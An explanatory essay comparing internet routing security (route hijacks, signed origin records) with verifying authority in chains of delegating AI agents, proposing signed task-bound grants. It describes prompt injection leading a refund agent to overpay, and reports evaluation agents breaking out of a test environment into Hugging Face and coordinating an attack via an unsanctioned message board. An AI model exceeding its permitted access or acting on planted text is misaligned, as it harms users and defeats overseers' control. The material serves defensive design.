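# Tracing the origin of authority in chains of AI agents, with lessons from internet routing

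## Internet routing, AI delegation and the problem they share

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out, such as searching a database or making a payment. Agents now hand work to other agents, some of which belong to other companies, and a single request can pass through several agents before one acts on it. The last agent in the chain receives an instruction and a claim about who made the original request, but it often cannot check that claim or find out what limits that person set.

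Internet routing has had a version of this problem for decades. Networks learn where to send traffic from the routes their neighbours announce, and the neighbours are mostly passing on routes they received from other networks. Engineers have spent years adding signed records to this system and have not finished. Their experience applies to AI agents to the extent that the two systems work alike.

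### One route announcement

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately managed networks. A network with its own routing policy is called an autonomous system (AS) and has a number. An internet provider, a university or a large company may run one. Autonomous systems use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to each other which addresses they can reach. *BGP-4* (Rekhter, 2006) specifies the version in use today.

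BGP works with blocks of addresses called prefixes. The prefix 198.51.100.0/22 covers the 1,024 addresses from 198.51.100.0 to 198.51.103.255. The number after the slash counts the leading binary digits that all the addresses share, so a larger number means a smaller block. The prefix 198.51.100.0/24 covers only the first 256 of those 1,024 addresses.

Suppose a hosting company holds 198.51.100.0/22 and runs AS 64500. News of the prefix spreads like this:

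1. AS 64500 announces to its neighbour, AS 64501, that it can reach the prefix. The announcement carries a list of networks, the AS path, which at this point reads "64500".
2. AS 64501 stores the route, puts its own number at the front of the list and announces the prefix to AS 64502. The path now reads "64501 64500".
3. AS 64502 can now send traffic for any of the 1,024 addresses to AS 64501, which will forward it to AS 64500.

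The last number in the list identifies the origin, the network that claims to host the prefix. Data flows in the opposite direction to the announcement. The list also prevents loops, because an AS that finds its own number in the list discards the announcement.

A router may receive several routes to the same prefix. Business agreements between networks influence the choice, and a shorter AS path often decides it. When two routes cover the same address with blocks of different sizes, the router instead uses the smaller block, called the most specific prefix. This lets a company route one office's traffic over a separate line, but it also helps an impostor. If AS 64510 announces 198.51.100.0/24 without any right to those 256 addresses, routers that accept the announcement will send their traffic to AS 64510, however long the AS path.

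BGP by itself offers no defence against this. NIST's *Border Gateway Protocol Security and Resilience* (2025), a draft guide from the US standards institute, lists the checks that the original design left out. A network could not verify that a distant network had the authority to originate a prefix, confirm that information from distant networks was authentic and unaltered, or detect an announcement that broke the business terms between neighbours. Securing the connection between AS 64501 and AS 64502 would not close these gaps. AS 64502 could then verify that the message came from AS 64501, but not that AS 64500 had announced the prefix or had any right to. Signed records of which networks may originate which prefixes now provide some of the missing checks.

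### Agents, tool calls and two protocols

The language model inside an agent only produces output; the program around it carries out actions. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, describes the cycle. The program gives the model its context: the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, and any results so far. The model's output selects a tool. The program invokes that tool, adds the result to the context and repeats the cycle until the task is finished or another stopping condition applies.

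A tool call is the request that the program sends at the third step. It names an operation, such as sending an email or transferring funds, and supplies the details. Nobody fixes the sequence of calls in advance. Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents* that the sequence emerges from whatever is in the context, which includes retrieved documents, tool results and messages from other agents, any of which an outsider may have influenced.

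An agent can also divide a task among other agents. Developers call the agent that divides the task an orchestrator and the agents that receive the parts sub-agents. A sub-agent may delegate in turn, and what looks like a tool to one agent can be another agent.

Two open protocols carry much of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools. A server lists its tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it accepts, and the agent's program sends a request that names a tool and fills in the inputs. The Model Context Protocol documentation describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model may choose and call them without a person selecting each one. It recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. It also requires servers to have proper access controls, but leaves most of the details of those controls to whoever runs the server. Model Context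 Protocol (2026) announced the July 2026 release when the protocol's main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month. That release copies the tool's name into a header of each web request, so a gateway between agent and tool can allow or block the call without reading the whole message.

Agent2Agent, or A2A, covers communication between agents. Google launched it in April 2025 and the first stable version followed in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), which counts more than 150 organisations behind it. An agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card and sends it a task. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, explains that the protocol assumes the receiving agent is opaque, so the sender sees the card, a task number and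 the task's successive states, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. An agent that accepts work over A2A commonly calls MCP tools to do it, so one chain can involve both protocols.

Neither protocol defines what a delegated task permits. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that builds identity tools for agents, examines how the A2A specification handles this. An agent can stop in the middle of a task and ask for authorisation, and the request can travel back along the chain until it reaches a person. The specification deliberately does not define what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how anyone revokes it. An A2A message also has no standard field for the operation that the sender wants, so the receiving agent has to infer it from the message content, which is usually ordinary prose. An MCP call names its tool, which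 makes the final step of a chain the easiest place for a program to apply a precise rule.

### Proof of identity and proof of permission

A digital signature is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key produced the signature and that the message has not changed. Agent cards can carry signatures. According to Ghumare, a valid signature shows that the card is intact, but the client must still decide whether to give work to the organisation behind the key.

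A token is a data object that a program presents to a service as evidence of authority. A bearer token works for whoever holds it, so a stolen copy works as well as the original. Other tokens refer to a particular key, and whoever presents one must also prove control of that key.

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation establishes whether that party may do what it requests. Kasselman and colleagues recommend OAuth, a framework already widely used on the web, for both the human and the agent side of this. The user logs in to an authorisation server and approves the access, and the server gives the agent an access token that identifies the agent and the user to any service that receives it. The service may still have little information about the current task because, as Kasselman and colleagues note, an access token typically works for many transactions and so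 allows more than any one of them needs.

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in material that a model will read, so that the model follows the text as an instruction. This works because instructions and data reach the model in the same form. Muruaga treats the damage as a matter of authorisation, since an agent with no access to an outside communication tool cannot leak documents through one, whatever it reads. On this view, authorisation checks belong in a separate program that the model cannot influence, and nothing in the model's context, including a message from another agent, counts as permission.

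That is sound, and it applies even when no one is attacking the agent. AGNTCY cites an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which agents with a legitimate goal, solving a security benchmark, broke out of their test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in search of anything that might help. But it isn't enough, because the separate program also needs to know what the agent may do on this particular task. Taking the refund tool away from a refund agent would make it safe but would also stop it from doing its job.

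### The refund on order 4417

Alice handles complaints for an online shop. She authorises a planning agent, P, to refund up to $200 on order 4417. P needs the order's history and delegates the task to R, a records agent that another company runs. R looks up the order and passes the task on to F, a refund agent. F calls the refund tool, which moves the money.

One of the records R reads contains a planted claim that Alice approved $2,000. Perhaps the customer typed it into a delivery note. R's model treats the claim as a fact of the case, and F receives the task of refunding $2,000 on order 4417 with Alice's approval. F calls the tool for that amount.

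Every agent in this chain is genuine, including R, the records agent, and F, the refund agent, whose token is also genuine. If the shop lets F refund up to $5,000 on any order, the tool will authenticate F, confirm that the amount is within F's permissions and pay. AGNTCY distinguishes standing authority, which an agent has whatever it is working on, from task-bound authority, which belongs to one job. The $200 authority Alice gave P was task-bound, and the tool never received it.

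To refuse the call, the tool would above all need a statement of Alice's limit, signed so that R and F cannot forge it. The statement would have to give the order number and the amount in a form that a program can compare with the call. The tool could then reject $2,000 without anyone having to spot the planted line. If Alice did raise the limit, she would sign a new statement, so the tool could tell a real change from a sentence in a delivery note, which would lack her signature.

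The tool needs more than the limit. An agent with no part in the job might have obtained a copy of Alice's statement, so the tool also needs evidence linking this request to the statement by showing that P gave the work to R and R gave it to F. It needs a reason to accept that Alice may approve refunds for this shop, and a way to check whether she has withdrawn her approval. It also has to refuse any call without the evidence, because otherwise an agent could avoid the limit by leaving the evidence out.

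AGNTCY has published a sample token along these lines for a different job, restarting a payments service. It lists the user, two agents acting in turn for that user, the task, the one permitted action and the one service it applies to. It also has an expiry time and a reference to the key that the presenter must hold. The sample is an illustration, and AGNTCY was not issuing such tokens when it published it in August 2026.

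A record of the handovers would also help Alice afterwards. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled and no way to show which of the three agents was at fault. The paper proposes that every participant keep linked records so that an auditor can reconstruct what happened. In Alice's case, the records could show that the $2,000 figure first appeared at R, but only after the shop had paid.

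### How the two systems line up

Like AS 64501 in the routing example, R can pass on something false in good faith, and the next party has only the message to judge by. In the refund, Alice is the principal, the person whose authority the agents exercise, and her statement of what they may do is a grant. The delegation chain is the series of handovers from Alice to the agent that finally acts. An enforcement point is a program outside the model that checks a request's authority before the tool carries it out.

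| Internet routing | Agent delegation | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Origin AS | Principal | Alice |
| AS path | Delegation chain | Alice to P to R to F |
| Prefix | Scope of the grant | Up to $200 on order 4417 |
| Router | Enforcement point | A check in front of the refund tool |

The comparison between a routing prefix and the scope of a grant is the loosest. An impostor would choose a narrower prefix because it takes traffic away from a broader one, whereas a narrower grant allows less.

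*Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)* (Michalak, 2026) explicitly models its scheme for controlling agents' actions on the signed origin records of internet routing. Michalak submitted it to the IETF as an individual draft, which expired in October 2026.

Two differences could undermine much of the comparison. The first is that internet addresses come from a single registry hierarchy, while tasks have no such registry. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority allocates blocks of addresses to five regional registries, which, as NIST describes, pass smaller blocks to internet providers and other organisations. Anyone disputing who holds 198.51.100.0/22 can therefore consult a registry. With tasks, the right to refund order 4417 comes from the shop and the right to read R's records comes from R's company, and no body above both certifies who may grant what.

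The other difference is that a task changes as agents pass it on, even when every agent is honest. AS 64502 ordinarily receives the same prefix that AS 64500 announced, so a program can compare it exactly with a signed record. But "Refund up to $200 on order 4417" might leave P as a request to resolve a complaint about a late parcel, and reach F as an instruction to compensate the customer in full. A program has no equally exact test of whether the instruction F received still falls within what Alice approved.

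## Authority that is claimed but never proved

Authority is claimed but not proved when the recipient accepts a statement because a known neighbour repeated it. Even if the neighbour is honest and the connection is secure, the statement may not have come from anyone entitled to make it. In BGP the statement is a route announcement, and between agents it is usually a sentence, such as the planted line in the refund example.

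Internet operators have dealt with false claims of this kind since the 1990s. Three well-documented cases range from a malfunctioning router to a theft.

### AS 7007, 1997

At 11:30 on the morning of 25 April 1997, a customer's network sent about 23,000 routes, a large part of the internet's routing table at the time, to an internet provider's border router, numbered AS 7007. Operators call this a route leak, which occurs when a network passes routes on beyond their intended audience. The provider had no filter to reject the routes. Bono (1997), its director of network services, called this "our error" when explaining the failure to other operators the next day in *7007 Explanation and Apology*.

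The router then broke the routes into smaller blocks and deleted their AS paths, for reasons he could not explain. The announcements now listed only AS 7007, falsely identifying it as the origin of addresses all over the internet. The number of routes passed 73,000. Because routers use the most specific prefix, networks that accepted the false routes used them instead of the genuine ones.

The routes spread through Sprint, a large carrier. Bono's staff cut the connection to Sprint at 11:45 and unplugged all their equipment at 12:15. Ten minutes later, Sprint called to say that it was still receiving routes from the unplugged router. Avi Freedman, quoted in *7007* (Barber, 1997), kept resetting his own network's connections to get rid of the routes, but they came back because Sprint, UUNET and MCI still held copies. Some lasted until about seven in the evening. Nobody in these exchanges estimated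 the cost of the damage. In *Wow, AS7007!*, Misel (1997), a network operator, reported that "most of the internet disappeared" from the router he was working on.

### Pakistan Telecom and YouTube, 2008

YouTube (AS 36561) announced the prefix 208.65.152.0/22. On 24 February 2008 Pakistan set out to block the site within the country, and at 18:47 UTC Pakistan Telecom (AS 17557) announced 208.65.153.0/24. This false claim covered only a quarter of the addresses in YouTube's prefix, but that quarter included all three addresses of youtube.com.

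Pakistan Telecom's upstream provider, PCCW Global, passed the announcement on to the rest of the internet, and routers around the world began sending YouTube's traffic to Pakistan. *YouTube Hijacking*, a case study by RIPE NCC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in Europe, found that the route reached its widest extent within two minutes.

YouTube responded after 80 minutes, at 20:07, by announcing the same /24 itself. Routers then had two equally specific routes, and many chose the one with the shorter AS path. At 20:18 YouTube announced the two halves of the /24 as separate /25 blocks, and any router that received them sent the traffic to YouTube again. PCCW withdrew the false route at 21:01, two hours and fourteen minutes after it first appeared. RIPE NCC's data cannot show how many people lost access in that time.

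### Amazon's DNS addresses, 2018

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into addresses. Amazon runs DNS servers for its customers, and in April 2018 it announced their addresses in /23 blocks. At 11:05 UTC on 24 April, eNet, an internet provider in Ohio, began announcing five /24 blocks from within those blocks, the first of them 205.251.192.0/24. eNet was thereby claiming to host 1,280 of Amazon's addresses.

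Cloudflare's *BGP leaks and crypto currencies* (2018) explains how the theft worked. Servers the attackers controlled received the diverted DNS queries and answered only those for myetherwallet.com, a site where people managed their Ether, a cryptocurrency. The answers sent visitors to a copy of the site hosted by a Russian provider. Browsers warned that the copy's security certificate was not trustworthy, but some visitors clicked through and logged in, and the attackers used their login details on the real site to move the money. People could be victims if their DNS service had accepted the false route, even if their own network had not.

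The false routes lasted a little under two hours. Virus Bulletin's *$150k in cryptocurrency stolen through combined BGP-DNS hijack* (2018) puts the loss at $150,000. The routes could have spread further. Siddiqui's *What Happened?* (2018) names four networks that accepted them from eNet, of which Hurricane Electric did the most to spread them. It also names three large carriers, Level 3, Cogent and NTT, whose filters kept them out. One monitoring company saw the false routes at 15% of its measuring points.

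### Why a neighbour could not tell an accident from an attack

Bono insisted that his company had done nothing malicious, and nobody has shown otherwise. Pakistan Telecom meant to divert traffic, but only within Pakistan. A network specialist quoted by Data Center Knowledge thought the worldwide announcement was "probably a simple mistake by an engineer". The Amazon case was clearly a crime, but eNet may not have been responsible. Cloudflare points out that one of eNet's customers could have made the announcement.

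None of this was visible in the announcements. PCCW received a prefix and an AS path with its own customer at the end, and BGP has no field for the reason behind a route. The claim was new, but that alone didn't make it suspicious, since a company that moves one office to a different provider also produces a small block with an unfamiliar origin. YouTube's emergency announcement of its own /24 was new as well. Routers that held both versions chose between them largely by distance, which is unrelated to who holds the addresses.

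A network deciding whether to accept a route should check whether the origin AS is authorized to originate the prefix, rather than examine the sender's motive. That check would have stopped all three. Motive matters more once networks make this check, because an attacker will look for a way around it, for instance by putting the rightful origin's AS number at the end of a forged path.

### Registries and filters

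Operators knew in 1997 that a provider could filter announcements by keeping a list of the prefixes each customer may announce and rejecting everything else. On the day of the AS 7007 failure, Misel wrote that such filters at the large carriers should have prevented it, and the reply was "Mostly." Operators set up routing registries to make the lists easier to build. These are public databases in which a network records the prefixes it originates, and software can turn the entries into router settings. RIPE NCC ran one and recommended it after the YouTube incident.

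This works well for a provider with a few small customers, but it did not protect the internet as a whole, partly because nobody had to take part. On the day of the theft, Cloudflare looked up Amazon's addresses in the registries and found entries that already listed Amazon's AS as the origin. Hurricane Electric could have used these public entries to reject eNet's announcement.

The problem was worse for networks further away. CircleID's *Pakistan Hijacks YouTube* describes it as "one of transitive trust". PCCW could have limited what Pakistan Telecom announced, and more distant networks relied on it to do so. To check for themselves, they would have needed a list covering PCCW's customers, those customers' customers, and so on. By 2018 the routing table held more than 700,000 routes.

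Filters also block correct routes. Ulevitch (2008), in *RIPE NCC publishes case study of hijack*, observed that none of the providers YouTube paid to carry its traffic seemed to have accepted its emergency /24. He blamed filters that listed exact prefix sizes. The smaller /25 blocks reached only 21 of the networks that supplied RIPE NCC with data, compared with 112 for YouTube's original /22. A filter built from last month's list will reject a legitimate change made since then, which gives operators a reason to keep their filters loose.

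Finally, an ordinary registry entry carried no certificate tying it to the holder of the addresses, so a network that consulted one was still relying on an unproven claim, though a more public one. RIPE NCC's case study ends by mentioning that its community was discussing digital certificates for address blocks.

### Unproved claims between agents

An agent that receives delegated work is in much the same position as PCCW. *PCM* (2026), which proposes messages that carry their own evidence, points out that when a false claim is accepted at one handover, every later agent starts from that claim.

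Unlike a router, which applies fixed rules to an announcement, an agent's model can in principle question what it reads. But according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models are generally not trained to question a user's authority. An agent that lacks permission for an action can therefore get it done by asking an agent that has permission.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, measured how far three models would rely on an unproved claim of authority. In a typical task, the model reads that someone has approved an expense and can either pay it or ask for confirmation. A hidden record determines whether the approval is real. The model sees the same text either way, so the test measures its willingness to act on the claim, not its skill at detecting lies. When the claim was false and unsigned, Claude Sonnet 5 never chose to pay,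 while Nemotron 3 Super chose to pay in 50% of trials and Llama 4 Maverick in 98.3%. Adding metadata that conferred no authority raised Nemotron's figure to 83.3%.

These were proposals, and no tool carried them out. In a separate test with invalid proofs of approval, Nemotron and Llama requested the action in more than half of the trials. A program in front of the tool blocked every request because it was written to reject invalid proofs. The tasks were synthetic, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often this happens in real use. The difference between models matters more, because without a check at the tool, Alice's money would depend on which model the refund agent used, and the shop may not know which one it is when another company runs the agent.

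### Impersonation

Many agents go further than repeating a claim about the user and present themselves as the user. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for trading one token for another, defines impersonation as one party receiving another's rights within some context and being "indistinguishable" from them there. In delegation, by contrast, the agent keeps its own identity and openly acts for someone else.

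Suppose Alice gives the planning agent her own access token, and it passes the token to the refund agent. The shop's system then identifies the refund agent as Alice. If the agent pays out $2,000, the log will show that Alice refunded $2,000, exactly as if she had typed the figure herself. AS 7007's router replaced the real origins with its own number. Impersonation instead keeps the origin and erases the agents, so the record looks more respectable but is no more useful to an investigator.

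Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), a security practitioner's article, describes two further problems. The agent gets all of the user's permissions, however small the job, and the user cannot revoke the agent's access without revoking her own. In the article's example, an agent follows instructions planted in a web page and exports a customer list at two in the morning, but the company's monitoring shows an employee with the proper access running an ordinary export.

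The practice persists because it is convenient and because existing systems were built around people. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that unmodified OAuth pushes developers into either replaying the user's token or giving the agent a fixed key with broad access. Some agents use websites through a browser, as a person would, and the site may have no sign that an agent is involved. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, recommends tokens that identify both the user who delegated the work and the agent doing it.

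MCP now prohibits one form of the problem. According to Darinor, its specification has required servers since June 2025 to reject tokens issued for a different service, so a server that receives Alice's token should not be able to reuse it elsewhere. But even a token that names two parties may not record what Alice approved.

### What agent frameworks check by default

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software kit that handles the cycle of model output and tool calls. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined the frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and MCP's authorisation rules. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling what agents can do.

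They assume that an attacker controls everything the model outputs, and ask whether the agent can still exceed the authority it received. They consider four threats:

- A confused deputy is an agent with genuine authority that planted text persuades to use it for the attacker's ends.
- In token theft and replay, an attacker copies a token and uses it from somewhere else.
- In privilege escalation, planted text leads an agent to obtain or use permissions that its task does not need.
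- A compromised sub-agent does damage beyond its own task because it received too much authority.

The paper derives eight requirements from these threats. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen meet none of them by default. The table gives the paper's ratings for MCP.

| Requirement | What it demands | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Every handover traces back to a human's grant | Partial |
| Attenuation | A handover can narrow authority but never widen it | Absent |
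| Bound tokens | A stolen token does not work for the thief | Partial |
| Short lifetimes | Tokens expire quickly | Provided |
| Key rotation | Keys and secrets change automatically | Partial |
| Revocation | A withdrawal promptly reaches the enforcement points | Partial |
| Audit | A tamper-evident log links each action to its delegation chain | Absent |
| Outside enforcement | A program other than the model decides what to allow | Partial |

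The evidence behind these ratings is uneven. Dantuluri and Sundi ran code only for LangGraph, where they replaced the model with a script and saw calls outside the agent's task go through. For CrewAI and AutoGen they inspected the code that executes tools, and for MCP they read the July 2026 specification. They conclude that the three frameworks protect against none of the four threats, and that MCP protects only against token replay, and only partly, because each token names the server it is for. They also rate MCP in a separate comparison of standards, where their verdicts on key rotation, revocation and audit differ from these, so those three entries deserve little weight.

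"Open" here means the developer has to add the protection. None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorisation system, and a careful company could build one around any of them. But Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which more than 40% offered their tools with no authentication. They also cite an independent audit of an overlapping set of frameworks, including LangGraph, which found that none, by default, checked the details of each call against the agent's permissions.

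The second half of the paper tests a remedy called a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. At each handover, the broker issues a new token that covers only the sub-task, expires soon and works only for the receiving agent. It then checks every tool call against the token without using the model. In the comparison system, all agents share one broad bearer token and the model decides what to allow. All four attacks succeeded against the shared token, and the broker stopped them all. The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its own design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. As the authors expected, a stolen token did work when the thief could also impersonate the agent it belonged to.

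The best-known result comes from a simulation of 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions with the shared token and an average of 1.5 with the broker.

The size of that gap reflects how Dantuluri and Sundi set up the simulation. The environment had 8,100 actions, the tasks needed one or two, and a larger environment would have widened the gap. They acknowledge this and stress instead that the broker's figure stays the same as the environment grows. That is a real advantage, though it follows from the design. They tested the broker without a live model or real tools, have not connected it to any of the frameworks, and have not released its code.

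The broker stops a confused deputy only when the call exceeds the grant. It can refuse the $2,000 refund because Alice's grant stops at $200. But if a planted note leads the refund agent to request a $200 refund on order 4417 for a customer who is owed nothing, the broker will allow it because the call is within the grant.

### The agents on the message board

A case from July 2026 raises the question of how much it would help to have better evidence of authority. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the OpenAI security evaluation whose agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on an unsanctioned board, and roughly 700 joined an attack that other agents on the board had begun.

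Agents handed out assignments and followed them, and some asked the board for consent before acting and obeyed when another agent objected. This only partly resembles a false route spreading from network to network, because assignments were not the most common reason agents gave for joining. METR used an AI model to sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 cited seeking information about how the evaluation scored them, and 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour. An agent could have several reasons, and METR did not check the sorting in detail.

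But the agents knew that the idea came from other agents, and many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. METR found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of the work. PCCW's routers had no information showing that Pakistan Telecom's claim was false, whereas these agents had their instructions and went ahead anyway. The failure was therefore mainly one of judgement, and proof that an assignment came from another agent rather than OpenAI would have given them no new information.

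The agents also developed their own signature scheme. After one accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 published keys so that others could verify their messages. A valid signature showed that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name, but it gave that agent no right to direct the others. If the scheme had worked perfectly, it would have made the attack better organised.

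## Proving who gave the first instruction

Origin authority is the right to start a chain, either by making the first announcement of a prefix or by setting the task that agents pass along. It is separate from identity. R's company could sign every message its records agent sends, and the refund tool could verify each signature, but nobody at that company may spend the shop's money.

Routing's signed records establish authority but almost nothing about identity. *A Profile for Route Origin Authorizations (ROAs)* (Snijders, 2024), the current standard, notes that the certificates behind the records provide "authorization but not authentication". A router can check that the holder of 198.51.100.0/22 has authorised AS 64500 to announce it without having the holder's name, which is not needed for choosing a route.

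### What a ROA contains

The digital certificates that RIPE NCC's community was discussing in 2008 became the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), which ties address blocks and AS numbers to their holders. A holder uses its certificate to sign a Route Origin Authorization (ROA), a record of which AS may originate a prefix. The hosting company that runs AS 64500 could publish this one:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
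|---|---|---|
| Version | 0 | Identifies the format; 0 is the only permitted value |
| AS number | 64500 | The network that may originate the prefix |
| Address family | IPv4 | Distinguishes the older, shorter addresses from IPv6 |
| Prefix | 198.51.100.0/22 | The block that the network may announce |
| Maximum length | 23 | The largest number allowed after the slash |

A ROA can list several prefixes but only one AS, so a company that announces its addresses from two networks publishes two ROAs. The maximum length is optional, and without it the ROA authorises only the exact prefix. With a maximum length of 23, AS 64500 may announce the whole /22 or either half of it, 198.51.100.0/23 or 198.51.102.0/23.

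A signature alone would prove little, because anyone can create a key and sign a claim to Amazon's addresses. Each ROA therefore includes a certificate that lists addresses the signer holds and traces back to the registries that allocate addresses. Before relying on a ROA, a network's software verifies the signature and the certificate, and it rejects the whole ROA if any prefix in it falls outside the certificate's addresses.

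The company publishes its ROA in a public repository. BGP announcements do not contain the ROA, so an impostor cannot get around it by leaving it out.

### Checking an announcement

Route Origin Validation (ROV) is the comparison of an announcement with the ROAs. Mohapatra, Scudder and colleagues (2013), in *BGP Prefix Origin Validation*, define the procedure. Software at each network regularly downloads the ROAs, verifies them and gives the routers a plain list of prefixes, maximum lengths and AS numbers. When an announcement arrives, the router works through these steps:

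1. It takes the announced prefix and the origin, which is the last AS number in the path.
2. It finds every entry on the list whose prefix equals or contains the announced prefix. Such an entry covers the announcement. If there is none, the result is "not found".
3. It looks among the covering entries for one with the same AS number as the origin and a maximum length no smaller than the announced prefix's length. A single match makes the announcement "valid".
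4. If at least one entry covers the announcement and none matches, the result is "invalid".

The hosting company's ROA, assuming no other ROA covers the same addresses, gives these results:

| Announced prefix | Origin | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198.51.100.0/22 | AS 64500 | Valid | Exact match |
| 198.51.102.0/23 | AS 64500 | Valid | 23 is within the maximum length |
| 198.51.100.0/24 | AS 64500 | Invalid | Right network, but 24 exceeds the maximum |
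| 198.51.100.0/22 | AS 64510 | Invalid | The ROA authorises only AS 64500 |
| 203.0.113.0/24 | AS 64510 | Not found | No ROA covers these addresses |
| 198.51.96.0/21 | AS 64510 | Not found | The announced block is larger than the ROA's |

The /21 in the last row is "not found" even though it contains all of the company's addresses. Huston and Michaelson explain that a large block may combine the addresses of several holders, only some of whom have published ROAs. Until all of them have, a router cannot reliably treat the announcement as invalid. A false /21 would also attract little of the company's traffic, because the genuine /22 is more specific.

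The result is only a label, and the standard forbids a router to discard an invalid route unless its operator has configured it to. Some operators may prefer to rank such routes lower. Two routers can also label the same announcement differently if one has a more recent copy of the ROAs, which Mohapatra and colleagues regard as unavoidable when there are many local copies of the data.

### The Celer Bridge theft

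ROV reads the origin from the AS path, and the sender of an announcement writes the path. Mohapatra and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can defeat the check by placing the authorised AS number at the end of a forged path. They recommend thinking of ROV more as protection against misconfiguration than as security in the strong sense.

In August 2022 an attacker used this method to rob users of Celer Bridge, a service for converting between cryptocurrencies. Madory reconstructed the theft for the network-monitoring company Kentik in *What can be learned from recent BGP hijacks targeting cryptocurrency services?*, and Kacherginsky did the same for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase in *Celer Bridge incident analysis*.

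One of Celer's servers, at 44.235.216.69, gave users' browsers the destination for their funds. Amazon hosted the server and announced its address from AS 16509 as part of 44.224.0.0/11, a block of about two million addresses. On 16 August the attacker added entries to AltDB, a free routing registry, that made it look as if the hosting company QuickHostUk (AS 209243) carried traffic for Amazon and for the prefix 44.235.216.0/24. The false entries helped get the announcement of that prefix through carriers' filters. QuickHostUk may itself have been a victim.

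The announcement of 44.235.216.0/24 appeared at 19:39 UTC on 17 August. Its path ended in AS 14618, another of Amazon's AS numbers, with QuickHostUk next to it. To other networks, QuickHostUk seemed to be passing on a route that Amazon had originated. Amazon had published a ROA that covered the prefix, and the announcement passed validation.

Three minutes later the attacker had a valid security certificate for Celer's server name, so users saw no browser warning like the one that visitors to the fake wallet site had to click past in the 2018 theft. The attacker's server then sent users to fraudulent contracts, which are programs on a blockchain, that took whatever users paid in. The first victim lost money at 19:51 and the last at 21:49. The route disappeared at 20:22 and returned three times before ending at 22:07, according to Madory, or 22:12, according to Kacherginsky. Amazon announced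 the same /24 itself about an hour later. The attacker took roughly $235,000 from 32 people, one of whom lost $156,000.

### How a loose maximum length helped

According to Madory, Amazon's broad authorisation allowed three of its networks to announce parts of this address space in blocks of any size from a /10 down to a /24. Amazon was not announcing 44.235.216.0/24 at the time, so there was no legitimate route of the same size to compete with the attacker's. Any router that accepted the attacker's route therefore sent all its traffic for those 256 addresses along it.

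According to Madory, if the ROA had authorised only AS 16509 and only the exact /11, a forged /24 would have been invalid. Arelion, the carrier through which the attacker's route reached the internet, rejects invalid routes. The attacker could still have passed the check by announcing the whole /11 with a forged origin. But that route would have had to compete with Amazon's own /11, and a forged path is normally longer because it contains the attacker's number as well as the victim's.

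The hosting company's ROA has a smaller version of this weakness. If AS 64500 announces only the /22, AS 64510 can announce 198.51.102.0/23 with the path "64510 64500". That announcement is valid, and half of the company's traffic goes to AS 64510. Leaving out the maximum length would make the false /23 invalid.

*The Use of maxLength in the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI)* (Gilad, Goldberg and colleagues, 2022) advises operators to authorise only the prefixes they announce and generally to avoid the maximum length field. It cites measurements from June 2017, when 12% of the prefixes in ROAs had a maximum length greater than their own length. Of those, 84% were open to this attack because they included smaller blocks that the rightful network was not announcing.

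Operators have reasons to authorise more prefixes than they announce. A company under a flood of hostile traffic may pay a specialist to announce a small block of its addresses, attract the traffic and filter it. A new ROA takes longer to reach other networks than a new route does, so the specialist's ROA has to exist before the attack, and until then it authorises a prefix that nobody is announcing. A strict ROA can also hinder a recovery like YouTube's in 2008, which depended on announcing smaller blocks. Gilad and colleagues accept these drawbacks because a strict ROA makes the hijack less likely in the first place.

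Keeping ROAs strict also takes work, because someone has to update them whenever the routes change. Madory reports that Comcast automated this job. In their 2026 survey of routing security, Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues point to Signed Prefix Lists, a proposal in which a network lists every prefix it intends to announce. They consider it a reasonable trade of "a little more maintenance for a lot less ambiguity".

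Neither remedy would prove that AS 14618 had sent the announcement. Madory thought the other AS number in the path might have exposed the forgery, because Amazon's new prefix reached every monitoring point through one little-known hosting company. ROV does not check that part of the path.

### A signed grant for Alice

A root grant is the signed statement that starts a delegation chain. In the refund example, it must contain everything the tool will compare with the call, all under a single signature. If Alice signed the order number and the amount separately, someone could use her approval of $200 for a different order.

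| Field | Alice's grant | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Alice, by her staff number at the shop | The tool could not tell whether the person who approved the refund may do so |
| Action | Refund order 4417 | An agent could use her approval for another order or another operation |
| Limit | $200 in total | An agent could pay $2,000, or pay $200 ten times |
| Recipient | The planning agent P, by its public key | Anyone with a copy could present the grant |
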